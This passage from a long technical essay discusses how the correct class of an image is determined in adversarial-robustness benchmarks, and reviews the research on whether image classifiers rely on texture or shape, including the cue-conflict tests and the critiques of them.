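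Evaluators are also constrained in picking the rule, though premise 4 might suggest otherwise. Goodfellow wants the budget to be as large as possible without changing the class, and a tester can get this wrong. To compare distance measures, he looked for the closest pairs of MNIST images from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. In L2, the closest pair, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart. Random noise that left a 4 readable moved it by 4.8, which is further than some 9s are from some 4s. In L-infinity, the closest pair were 0.76 apart and the same noise moved the 4 by only 0.3. Goodfellow therefore preferred L-infinity for extending labels.

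However, an alteration can change the digit people read without reaching the 9. A budget of 0.4 lets an attacker move every pixel of the 4 more than halfway towards the closest 9. The MNIST relabelling study later found that people read a different digit in some images altered by only 0.3. The evaluators had meant the budget to preserve the class, so their rule gave those images the wrong class by their own standard.

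The argument therefore shows only that evaluators stipulate the class a benchmark uses to score an altered image. A correct class could still exist apart from that stipulation, depending on what makes a class correct.

### What makes a class correct

The three main candidates for the correct class are the class of the object in front of the camera, the class that competent observers see in the image, and the class that best serves the task's purpose. The table applies each candidate to six cases. The scan and the malware aren't photographs of objects, so for them the first candidate refers to the patient's tissue and the program's behaviour.

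| Case | Object | Competent observers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda with faint noise | Panda | Panda | Panda |
| Handwritten 8, altered until people read a 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 to recover what the writer meant; 3 to read the image as it stands |
| Apple bearing a note that says "iPod" | Apple | Apple | Apple to sort fruit; "iPod" to find words in pictures |
| Desk and lamp in one photograph | Both | Both, or whichever they notice | Whichever the task asks about |
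| Scan of a tumour confirmed by biopsy | Tumour | Radiologists may disagree | Tumour, to decide on treatment |
| Disguised malware | Malware | Little to see | Malware, to protect a computer |

All three candidates give the same class for the panda. Elsayed and colleagues note that the added noise was smaller than one step of the colour scale in a standard 8-bit image file, so such a file could not store it.

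For the altered digit, the object and what observers see give different classes. A bank reading a cheque wants the number the customer wrote, while a program that reads documents aloud should say what a sighted reader would see. Suppose the attacker had instead added the same strokes to the paper with a pen before anyone scanned it. The object would then have been a 3, or at least no longer a plain 8, yet the scanned image could be identical to the one altered on a computer. This is a problem for the first candidate, because if the object determines the class, two identical images can belong to different classes, and no classifier that receives only the pixels can get both right.

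The apple example comes from a 2021 test in which OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, classified it as an iPod. People read the note and still see an apple, so CLIP's answer is an error under both of the first two candidates. A tool that searches for words in pictures could correctly return this photograph for "iPod", but only because that is a different task from classifying the object.

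In the case of the desk and the lamp, both classes are correct whether we judge by what is shown or by what observers report, but only one can count in the score. A stated purpose could determine which one to count, but a general collection of images such as ImageNet doesn't have one.

A tumour scan shows why agreement among observers isn't always enough to determine the correct class. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, point out that radiologists disagree with each other, and that one radiologist may read the same scan differently at different times. A biopsy examines the tissue itself and can prove all of them wrong. Suppose an attacker erases every visible sign of a tumour from the scan. The patient still has the tumour, so "healthy" is a false diagnosis, but nobody could find the tumour from that image. The hospital would probably want the system to answer "cannot tell",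 a class that many tests don't offer.

The correct class of a malware sample hardly depends on people's impressions. Henderson and colleagues note that disguised malware is still malware, so its correct class is known. Goodfellow suggests that tests of malware detectors should use changes that preserve what the code does. A tester can run the altered program and observe its behaviour instead of assuming that any change within a certain distance preserves the class, though someone still has to decide which behaviour counts as malicious.

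The second candidate also needs an account of who is competent. Elsayed and colleagues found that their altered images influenced people who saw them for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, but they let people with unlimited time determine the class. Expertise matters as well as viewing time. Goodfellow gives the example of the dhole, an Asian wild dog that is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and that many people couldn't name. If most observers called it a fox, it would still be a dhole. A competent observer of dholes is someone who can recognise them, and we can't test that ability without already knowing which animals are dholes.

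No single standard determines the correct class in every case. The depicted object works well as the standard when it is real and someone can check its class, but it helps little with images of things that never existed. Observers' judgments are a better standard when the class concerns appearance, as with a digit that people are meant to read. The purpose of the task determines which of these two standards matters, so it seems to be more a reason for choosing between them than a third standard.

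### An absolute standard or a construction

Goodfellow defines adversarial examples by their departure from "some absolute standard of correct behavior", not from human perception. He thinks human labels may be the best available approximation to that standard in object recognition. But people make mistakes and see optical illusions, and he hopes for classifiers that are harder to fool than people.

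Unlike a purely human standard, this position allows a classifier to be right when most people are wrong. It also allows for adversarial examples that fool people, as Elsayed and colleagues wanted, and explains why researchers who find a truck labelled "cat" call the label an error rather than an unusual opinion.

One of Goodfellow's own examples suggests where the standard comes from. He photographed an apple inside a mesh bag, and an image-recognition system could only tag the picture "material". His family's best guess was an apple, but they weren't sure. Goodfellow knew the answer because he had taken the picture. The standard was the object itself, which neither his family nor the system had access to. Calling the standard absolute is less helpful for a computer-made blend of a 4 and a 9, because there is no object to consult and an evaluator still doesn't know what the standard requires.

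Other researchers emphasise how much people decide when they make a dataset. Drawing on 30 months of working among AI teams, Florian Jaton argues in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (2024) that teams construct these datasets deliberately, and that the datasets and the algorithms built on them are therefore "limited and arbitrary". Högberg and colleagues argue at greater length that every ground truth results from decisions about what to observe, which classes to use and whose judgment to record, and that different decisions would have produced a different ground truth.

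In one of their examples, researchers trained a classifier to sort Martian terrain into 14 types and reached 74% accuracy. They then merged the types into 5 broader classes for the same pixels, and a newly trained classifier reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues argue that neither set is the right one until somebody says what it is for. Planners choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide which distinctions matter to them. Goodfellow's absolute standard can't settle which set is right, because a patch of ground can belong correctly to a class in each.

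People also stipulate a class when they don't know the true one. A well-known mushroom dataset puts every species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class and does not show which species those were. In a catalogue of new craters on Mars, a crater counted as fresh only if there were images from both before and after the impact. Högberg and colleagues say the catalogue probably labelled some fresh craters as "not fresh".

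A crater can be genuinely fresh only if its age doesn't depend on the catalogue, and an edible mushroom is edible whichever column it is listed in. These two examples fit Goodfellow's position at least as well as the constructionist one, because in each a person chose a label that may be false. The Mars terrain example is different, because choosing between 14 classes and 5 doesn't make any label false.

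Högberg and colleagues consider the objection that experts can serve as an oracle, or as neutral sensors that register what is there. They reply that disagreement among experts rules this out. Such disagreement is a good reason not to treat expert labels as infallible, but it doesn't show that there is no correct label. They also argue that more data can't remove the dependence on choices. This seems correct for the list of classes, since data about Martian ground can't determine how many types of terrain to distinguish.

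The two views are mostly compatible, because Jaton and Högberg et al. describe how people produce a dataset, while Goodfellow describes the standard by which a dataset could be wrong. They conflict only if "constructed" means that no such standard exists. That claim is plausible for the blend of a 4 and a 9 but not for the malware.

### A task where a formula gives the class

Adversarial errors in a task with no human labels would show that such labels are not the only cause of these errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built such a task in *Adversarial Spheres*, later renamed *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and its class is the sphere it lies on. The MNIST researchers later used these spheres for their classifier that ignores some coordinates.

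An attacker who moves a point along its own sphere can't change its true class. If the classifier's answer becomes wrong, we can establish the error from the formula without relying on anyone's perception.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose boundary between the classes was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. The boundary separates the classes perfectly if all its axes, measured from the centre, are between 1 and 1.3 long, the radii of the inner and outer spheres. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones, yet most of its axes were outside that range. Where an axis is shorter than 1, for example, part of the inner sphere sticks out through the boundary, and the network puts those points in the outer class. Random points almost never fall there, because in hundreds of dimensions a random point has a little of its length in each direction,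 so the effects of axes that are too short and too long tend to cancel out. An attacker can cause an error by moving a point towards a single bad axis.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier for this task. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and let n be the number of dimensions. The average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is then at most roughly

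Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, so the errors are close to nearly everything. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to about 0.21.

The proof uses the same kind of geometry as the theorems about concentration of measure. Of all regions that cover a given share of a sphere, a round cap is furthest from the other points on average. In high dimensions, even a cap is close to most of the sphere, so a set of errors of the same size but any other shape must be at least as close on average.

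The limit still allows a classifier with no errors, such as a rule that compares the distance from the centre with 1.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data, even under attack. The method uses the distances between data points, which are typically about 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. Learning the task robustly is much harder with ordinary networks.

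The result may also have little bearing on photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples on its own, because real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. Even so, the spheres show that a classifier can be right on almost every input and still make errors close to those inputs, even when no human judgment is involved in deciding the correct class.

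If an attacker can move points off the spheres, the evaluator again has to choose how to label them. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) labels a point −1 if its distance from the centre is 1.0, and +1 otherwise. This rule works for every point in the data, but applied literally to other points, it would put a point at distance 1.001 in the outer class. An evaluator could instead use the class of the nearest sphere, or decide that points between the spheres have no class.

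### Images with more than one defensible label

The correct class of a photograph can be hard to settle even before any attack. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk to classify the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. These people chose from all ten classes, whereas the students who made the dataset had checked whether each picture fitted a proposed class. Each person classified 200 images without a time limit. After removing 14 people who had failed attention checks, the researchers had 511,400 answers, about 51 for each image. They published the full spread of answers as the dataset CIFAR10H.

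Benchmarks usually keep only one class per image, either the most common answer or the one the dataset's makers chose. Peterson and colleagues argue that this is the best training target only if people would never give any other class. They suggest scoring a classifier's probabilities q against the whole spread of human answers p, using the cross-entropy

−Σ p(c) · log q(c),

where the sum runs over the classes c.

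Suppose that 60% of people call a blurred picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. One classifier gives cat a probability of 0.60 and dog 0.40, while another gives cat 0.99 and dog 0.01. If the only label is "cat", their losses are 0.51 and 0.01, so the second classifier does better. If the label is the full spread of answers, their losses are 0.67 and 1.85, so the first does better. Which classifier ranks higher therefore depends on how the score handles disagreement among people.

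Training on the human answers improved accuracy somewhat, even when measured against CIFAR-10's single labels. Averaged over eight network designs, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on those labels, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on images of related but unfamiliar kinds, such as zebras for the class "horse". Peterson and colleagues also report that the networks resisted adversarial attacks better.

Their dataset doesn't establish what makes a class correct. They treat human answers as the gold standard because they see no other way to measure how likely each class is. But the animal in the blurred picture was either a cat or a dog, and the 60–40 split describes the observers, who saw only 32 by 32 pixels. If the animal was a cat, Goodfellow could count the 40% who answered dog as wrong. An evaluator who cares about the animal has reason to use different labels from one who cares about what the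 picture conveys.

ImageNet has a different problem, since it gives each image exactly one class, although many of its photographs clearly show several things. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), trained annotators relabelled the test images of 625 classes. They marked every object that belonged to an ImageNet class, or recorded that there was none. About 40% of the images had more than one correct class, and about 5% had none.

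The choice of label can directly affect robustness scores. If a photograph of a desk and a lamp is labeled "desk", an attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's answer to "lamp", which is scored as an error even though the photograph contains a lamp.

Relabelling also involves choices. The annotators for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) aimed to include at least every object that a person notices within five seconds. A longer look would add labels and make some answers correct that now count as wrong. According to the study, accepting any of several labels is also more lenient, so the results aren't comparable with a decade of single-label scores. To restore a strict rule, the researchers also test classifiers on cropped images that contain one labelled object each. They note that earlier attempts to correct ImageNet produced labels inconsistent with each other.

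Some ImageNet labels are wrong, and these errors are more common in difficult tests. ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A consist of images that classifiers tend to get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard have a wrong label, or 44% after correcting for errors in the judging. In a sample of 140 images from ImageNet-A, the figure was 10%. Choosing images that classifiers get wrong also favours mislabelled ones, because a classifier that correctly names the object in a mislabelled image is marked wrong. Adversarial attacks also select for classifier errors, so altered images that no longer fit their labels are likely to be overrepresented among successful attacks.

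### Choices and facts

Before an evaluator can produce a robustness score, somebody has to choose:

- the list of classes, and whether it includes "none of these";
- the people who supply the labels, and the conditions in which they see the images;
- the rule for images on which people disagree or that show several things;
- the rule that extends the labels to altered images;
- the budget, and the distance that measures it.

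Once an evaluator has chosen how to determine the correct class, whether a classifier errs is a matter of fact. If an image of an 8 is altered so that people read it as a 3, and a classifier answers "8", the answer is correct by the original label and wrong by a panel's reading. But the evaluator cannot choose what the classifier answers or how the panel reads the image.

For a given set of choices, a classifier has one true robust accuracy, which can remain unknown because an attack gives only an upper estimate of it. When a stronger attack lowers the estimate, researchers learn that the classifier was less robust than they had thought. They could not learn this if the evaluator had stipulated the result as well as the standard.

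Some choices are easier to justify than others. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. If a classifier ranks first under all of them, the choice hardly matters for that ranking. If the ranking changes, the evaluator has to defend one choice by its purpose. Every reasonable choice gives the panda the same class, so calling that class a stipulation would be misleading. A small panel found that the original label no longer fitted about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set after attacks at the standard budget. For those images, whether the classifier was right can depend on the rule for extending labels.

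Copying labels to nearby inputs is harder to justify when the labels express human values. In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial Examples*, Wei Dai responds to the worry that an AI system searching for good actions might find unnatural options that its trained rating function wrongly rates highly. Adversarial training could correct this only if developers had ground-truth ratings for such options, and Dai doubts that they could copy a rating from one situation to every other within some distance of it. Asking people directly would be slow and costly, and Dai adds that human value judgments may have adversarial examples of their own.

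## Texture, shape and the cue-conflict test

People can't see non-robust features, but people and classifiers may also differ in how they use patterns that both can detect, such as an animal's outline and its fur. The best-known test of this uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The correct class for such an image is open to dispute, so the test measures whether a person or classifier follows shape or texture.

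### Texture, local shape and global shape

Texture is a pattern that looks much the same wherever you sample it, such as fur, brick or elephant skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an image region whose statistics stay constant from place to place. By this definition, a picture filled with similar objects, such as bottles, is also a texture because its statistics are roughly constant, even though each bottle has a shape.

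Global shape is an object's outline and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape is the form of an individual part, such as an ear or a wheel. An iPod and a comic book have similar rectangular outlines but different local shapes.

Whether a detail counts as local shape or texture depends partly on scale. For example, a single wrinkle in elephant skin is a small contour, but a thousand wrinkles together form a texture. Much of the later dispute about the test comes from this unclear boundary.

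### How the test works

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 classes such as cat, elephant, car and clock. They also collected 48 textures, three for each class. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while the textures for man-made objects often showed many copies of the object side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in their study classified correctly.

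They combined the two sets by style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2016. The method uses the internal values of an image classifier. Each layer of the classifier computes many features at every position in the image. The content of the object photograph is the record of which features are active at which positions. The style of the texture is a record of which features tend to be active together, regardless of position. If F_ik is the value of feature i at position k, the style of a layer is the set of values

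G_ij = Σ over k of F_ik · F_jk.

The algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new image until its content resembles the object photograph's and its style resembles the texture's. The result can be a cat's shape with the texture of elephant skin.

The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class, 1,280 in total. They excluded the 80 images in which the two classes were the same from the analysis.

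Ten people sat in a dark cabin and saw each image for 300 milliseconds according to the paper's main text, or 200 according to its appendix. The appendix's total of 47 minutes for the 1,280 images fits the shorter time. A noise pattern then appeared for 200 milliseconds to limit further visual processing and so make the comparison with networks fairer. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them to choose the object they saw and stated that no answer was right or wrong.

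The four networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. They are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the test's 16 classes, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

They then calculated the shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture).

A network's shape bias is the share of its answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. If a network gives the shape class for 20 images, the texture class for 60 and some other class for 20, its shape bias is 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%.

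| Observer | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Given an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. Its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

Geirhos and colleagues had first tested people and networks on pictures with little or no texture. People recognised black silhouettes and line drawings much better than the networks did. But the networks might have failed only because such pictures look nothing like the photographs used in training. Cue-conflict images are statistically closer to photographs. On these images, deeper networks and smaller ones also favoured texture, as did a network trained on a different collection of photographs.

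### Preference and accuracy

The figures in the table are not accuracies, because no real cat with elephant skin was photographed whose species could settle the image's class. Most people call it a cat. If an evaluator makes that the correct answer, the networks score badly because the evaluator has chosen the human preference as the standard. Someone with a different purpose, such as a customs officer looking for products made of elephant leather, would want the texture class.

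Geirhos and colleagues avoid this problem by counting both classes as correct. A shape bias of 22% therefore means that when ResNet-50 named one of the two classes in the image, it named the texture class 78% of the time, and those answers don't count as errors.

People's preference for shape doesn't seem to depend on how they understood the question. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore shape and click on the texture class. These people still gave many shape answers, which suggests that shape was hard to ignore in so short a time. Ten more people, told to ignore texture, answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions.

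### Recognising objects from small patches

A preference for texture would be less surprising if texture were enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019), Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge tested how well images can be classified from small patches. They modified ResNet-50 so that each internal feature could depend on only a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. These networks, called BagNets, combine evidence from the squares but cannot use long-range relations between them. The largest squares each cover about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

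Geirhos and colleagues counted a network's answer as right if the correct class was among its five best guesses. The BagNet with 9-pixel squares scored 70.0%, the one with 17-pixel squares 80.3% and the one with 33-pixel squares 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers then trained and tested the same networks on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. ResNet-50 still scored 79.0%, but the BagNets fell to 10.0%, 29.3% and 48.9%, respectively.

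BagNets can classify most ImageNet photographs without using an object's overall shape, but this does not show that ordinary networks work the same way. Nicholas Baker and colleagues examined ordinary networks in *Deep Convolutional Networks Do Not Classify Based on Global Object Shape* (2018) and concluded that these networks do not rely on global shape to classify objects. Their conclusion leaves open whether the networks use texture, local shape or both.

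### Scores of newer models

Some newer models match or exceed the human score. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), co-authored by Geirhos, tested three text-to-image models as classifiers by comparing how well each class name accounted for an image. Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%. People averaged 96%, with individuals ranging from 92% to 99%. The previous record belonged to ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and exchange information between them, even distant ones, in every layer.

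The transformer design alone doesn't produce such scores. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of only 21% to 34% for six transformer-based networks trained on ImageNet. It also reports no clear shape preference across three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), networks trained with guidance from language followed shape more often than standard ones, though the test used a smaller set of cue-conflict images made for that study.

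Some models take an image as input and answer in words. Burgert and colleagues, whose own experiments are described below, cite *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), by Paul Gavrikov, Geirhos and others, as evidence that these models use shape in a more human-like way than purely visual networks do.

Small differences between published scores mean little. Geirhos and colleagues measured 42.9% for AlexNet and 17.2% for VGG-16, but Kim and colleagues got 26% and 11% when they repeated the test. Both groups got 22% for ResNet-50. They may have used different trained copies of the older networks. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that scores also vary a good deal from class to class, so the overall score depends on how the class scores are combined. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports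 the median over classes, while Geirhos and colleagues used the average.

### Objections to the images and the answer screen

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that three features of the cue-conflict test push networks towards texture and people towards shape.

The style transfer used to make cue-conflict images copies colour and pieces of contour as well as texture. In one image that combines the shape of a boat with the texture of chairs, parts of chairs remain visible. A network that answers "chair" may therefore have recognised the local shape of a chair rather than its texture.

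Geirhos and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that a texture made of many bottles contains the shape of each bottle, but they still called the whole a texture because its statistics are constant. Under their definition, a network that recognises one of those bottles has used texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would say that it has used local shape.

Their second objection is that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Convolutional networks pool evidence from all positions, so the texture class has more evidence in its favour.

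Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for this objection in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images after removing the background texture. Shape bias rose substantially, by about as much as it does when developers train networks on repainted photographs, even though neither the networks nor the objects' shapes had changed.

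A control experiment in the original paper supports the same conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with the texture of another class and left the background white. The networks still differed from people, but their texture bias was weaker. The researchers thought these results were harder to interpret because the filled silhouettes don't separate shape from texture as clearly.

The third objection is that the 16 icons on the answer screen were simple silhouettes, so someone unsure whether to answer "cat" or "elephant" might click on the icon that resembles the outline they just saw. The control experiment with different instructions doesn't rule this out, because those participants presumably saw the same icons. Burgert and colleagues used written class names instead, but their images had no conflicting cues, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the icons contributed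 to the 95.9%.

Burgert and colleagues also question whether a network's preference between conflicting cues shows which cue it depends on. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue when the two conflict, yet depend mostly on the other in ordinary photographs, where both indicate the same class. To test this dependence, they propose removing one cue at a time and measuring how far the network's accuracy falls.

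### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used 50 photographs from each of the same 16 classes, 800 in all, and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. Each tile is about 75 pixels wide and often contains whole parts of the object.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
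- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. They chose from a list of class names or clicked "not clear". The table shows the accuracy of people and some of the networks as a share of their accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

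| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
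| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost only a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed away texture, but nearly three quarters when the researchers shuffled small tiles. Shuffling preserves the surface pattern inside each tile, so a network that relied only on texture should have done well. The network did fairly well with large tiles, so it seemed to need structures that fit inside a 75-pixel tile but not a 37-pixel one. Burgert and colleagues call this a reliance on local shape.

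They found a similar pattern when they tested a standard ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of classes, with exceptions including corn, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls. When they suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. The order of importance differed for other kinds of image. Networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures depended heavily on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

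The comparison between texture and local shape is uneven, however. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained after their alterations, on a scale where the original image scores 1. A filter with nearly the same settings left a texture score of 0.52, while shuffling small tiles left a shape score of 0.18. The network may have lost less accuracy under the filter because the filter removed less texture than the shuffling removed shape. They acknowledge that their alterations reduce a cue without eliminating it and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

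Those edges can also disrupt texture. If a BagNet reads squares 33 pixels wide, only about 2% of the possible squares would lie entirely inside one 37-pixel tile. The rest would cross a seam and mix unrelated parts of the picture. A network that recognised only small surface patterns could also fail for this reason, so the 28% is not clear evidence for local shape over texture.

The figure also depends on how answers were scored. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if the network gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. When they instead took the most probable class as the answer, the standard ResNet-50 scored 36%. People had no such threshold, though they could decline to answer. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, so they were easy for that network and may not be typical of ImageNet.

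People still did better than the standard ResNet-50. On the same shuffled tiles, people kept 76% of their accuracy, while the network kept 28% or 36%. But the results don't support a simple contrast between people who use shape and networks that use texture. Shuffling small tiles reduced accuracy the most for both. The modern training procedure more than doubled ResNet-50's score without changing its design, and CLIP nearly matched people on all four kinds of alteration.

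### Measuring each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues also doubt that style transfer separates shape from texture, because the method defines both through a network's internal features, which may not match what people mean by the words. They also compared networks' accuracy on each class across different kinds of image. Accuracy on the shape in cue-conflict images correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, which suggests that cue-conflict images convey contours better than overall form.

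Style transfer also gives no control over how much of each cue the image contains. In one example, elephant skin covers a keyboard so thickly that the keyboard is unrecognisable. An answer of "elephant" is then little evidence of a preference for texture over shape, because texture is the only cue left.

Another objection to the shape-bias score is that, as a ratio, it does not measure how well a network uses either cue. Suppose one network gives the shape class for 8% of images and the texture class for 2%, and another gives them for 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, though the second uses each cue ten times as often. A network's shape bias can also rise because the network has become worse at recognising texture.

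Kim and colleagues stored the parameters of ResNets with less and less numerical precision. As precision fell, the networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. Separate tests of shape and texture showed that the networks were getting worse at both.

The other objection is that a network can get credit for a shape it didn't rank first if the evaluator accepts only a few classes. For an image with a cat's shape, a network trained on 1,000 classes might rank "rabbit" first and "cat" second. If "rabbit" isn't an accepted class, the answer becomes "cat". With all 1,000 classes available, the convolutional networks in the study named the shape class for 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture class for 21%. About three quarters of their answers matched neither.

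The shorter list's effect on the ratio varies by network. It raised ResNet-50's shape bias only from 19% to 22%, but lowered that of one network with strong adversarial training from 90% to 74%.

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 images in 20 classes, to replace the cue-conflict test. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten recognised mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. For a shape image, they isolated the object, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them. Unlike a cue-conflict image, each image contains only one of the two cues.

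The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. If r_i is that position for image i, the sensitivity to a cue is the average over its N images:

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_i.

The correct class counts as 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second, and 1/100 if hundredth. The table compares the two sensitivities with shape bias on the old images, calculated with the full class list. CMT-B is a network that combines convolutions with a transformer.

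| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias, cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 0.05 | 0.72 | 5% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 0.24 | 0.80 | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 19% |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 34% |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 | 33% |

The BagNets recognised texture well and shape badly, as expected from their design. ResNet-50 recognised both about equally, so its strong texture bias on the old images doesn't mean it recognises shape worse than texture. Convolutional networks whose features depend on larger areas of the image were more sensitive to shape and less to texture. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, were significantly more sensitive to shape.

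The ratio can fail to show an increase in shape sensitivity when texture sensitivity also increases. Eight ResNet-50s trained with modern methods had a shape bias between 19% and 22% on the cue-conflict images, no higher than that of the standard version. On REFINED-BIAS, their shape sensitivity was about 0.75 to 0.85, compared with 0.56 for the standard version, and their texture sensitivity was higher too.

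Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people what they saw. Sixty-six classified REFINED-BIAS images, and the other 22 named both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. Fleiss' kappa measures their agreement, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Images | Cue | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS | Shape | 99% | 0.98 |
| REFINED-BIAS | Texture | 87% | 0.80 |
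| Cue-conflict | Shape | 78% | 0.73 |
| Cue-conflict | Texture | 42% | 0.29 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the textures in the cue-conflict images are ambiguous. Some surely are, and Geirhos and colleagues had noted that many of the images were hard for both people and networks. But nearly everyone in the original study recognised the same textures when each texture filled a picture on its own. People may fail to name elephant skin on a cat partly because the cat's shape distracts them, which would be a real feature of human perception.

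REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. People chose from a short list of classes while networks had to rank 1,000, so their scores can't be compared directly. Each image contains only one cue, so the test shows what a network can recognise but not which cue it follows when both are present. Kim and colleagues validated the test by checking that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised the shape score, which assumes those methods work as intended. The expected increases also did not appear reliably when the researchers used classes without a distinctive shape or texture.

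They criticize Burgert and colleagues' suppression method for not fully accounting for fine texture and for still relying on ratios. In their comparison, the method also didn't detect the expected effects of training for shape. The first criticism fits the fact that the filter left some texture behind. The second is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues divide each network's accuracy by its own accuracy on unaltered photographs and report both figures. The two groups agree on the main point, since neither finds that a standard ResNet-50 relies mainly on texture.

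### Visual anagrams

A network can do well on shape images by recognising a few distinctive contours, so neither alternative test shows whether it uses the object as a whole. To test this, Baker and James Elder had earlier cut silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the lower half and rejoined the pieces (*Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, 2022). This disturbs the overall form but keeps most of the local detail. Doshi and colleagues point out that the flip has no effect on symmetrical shapes and that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences.

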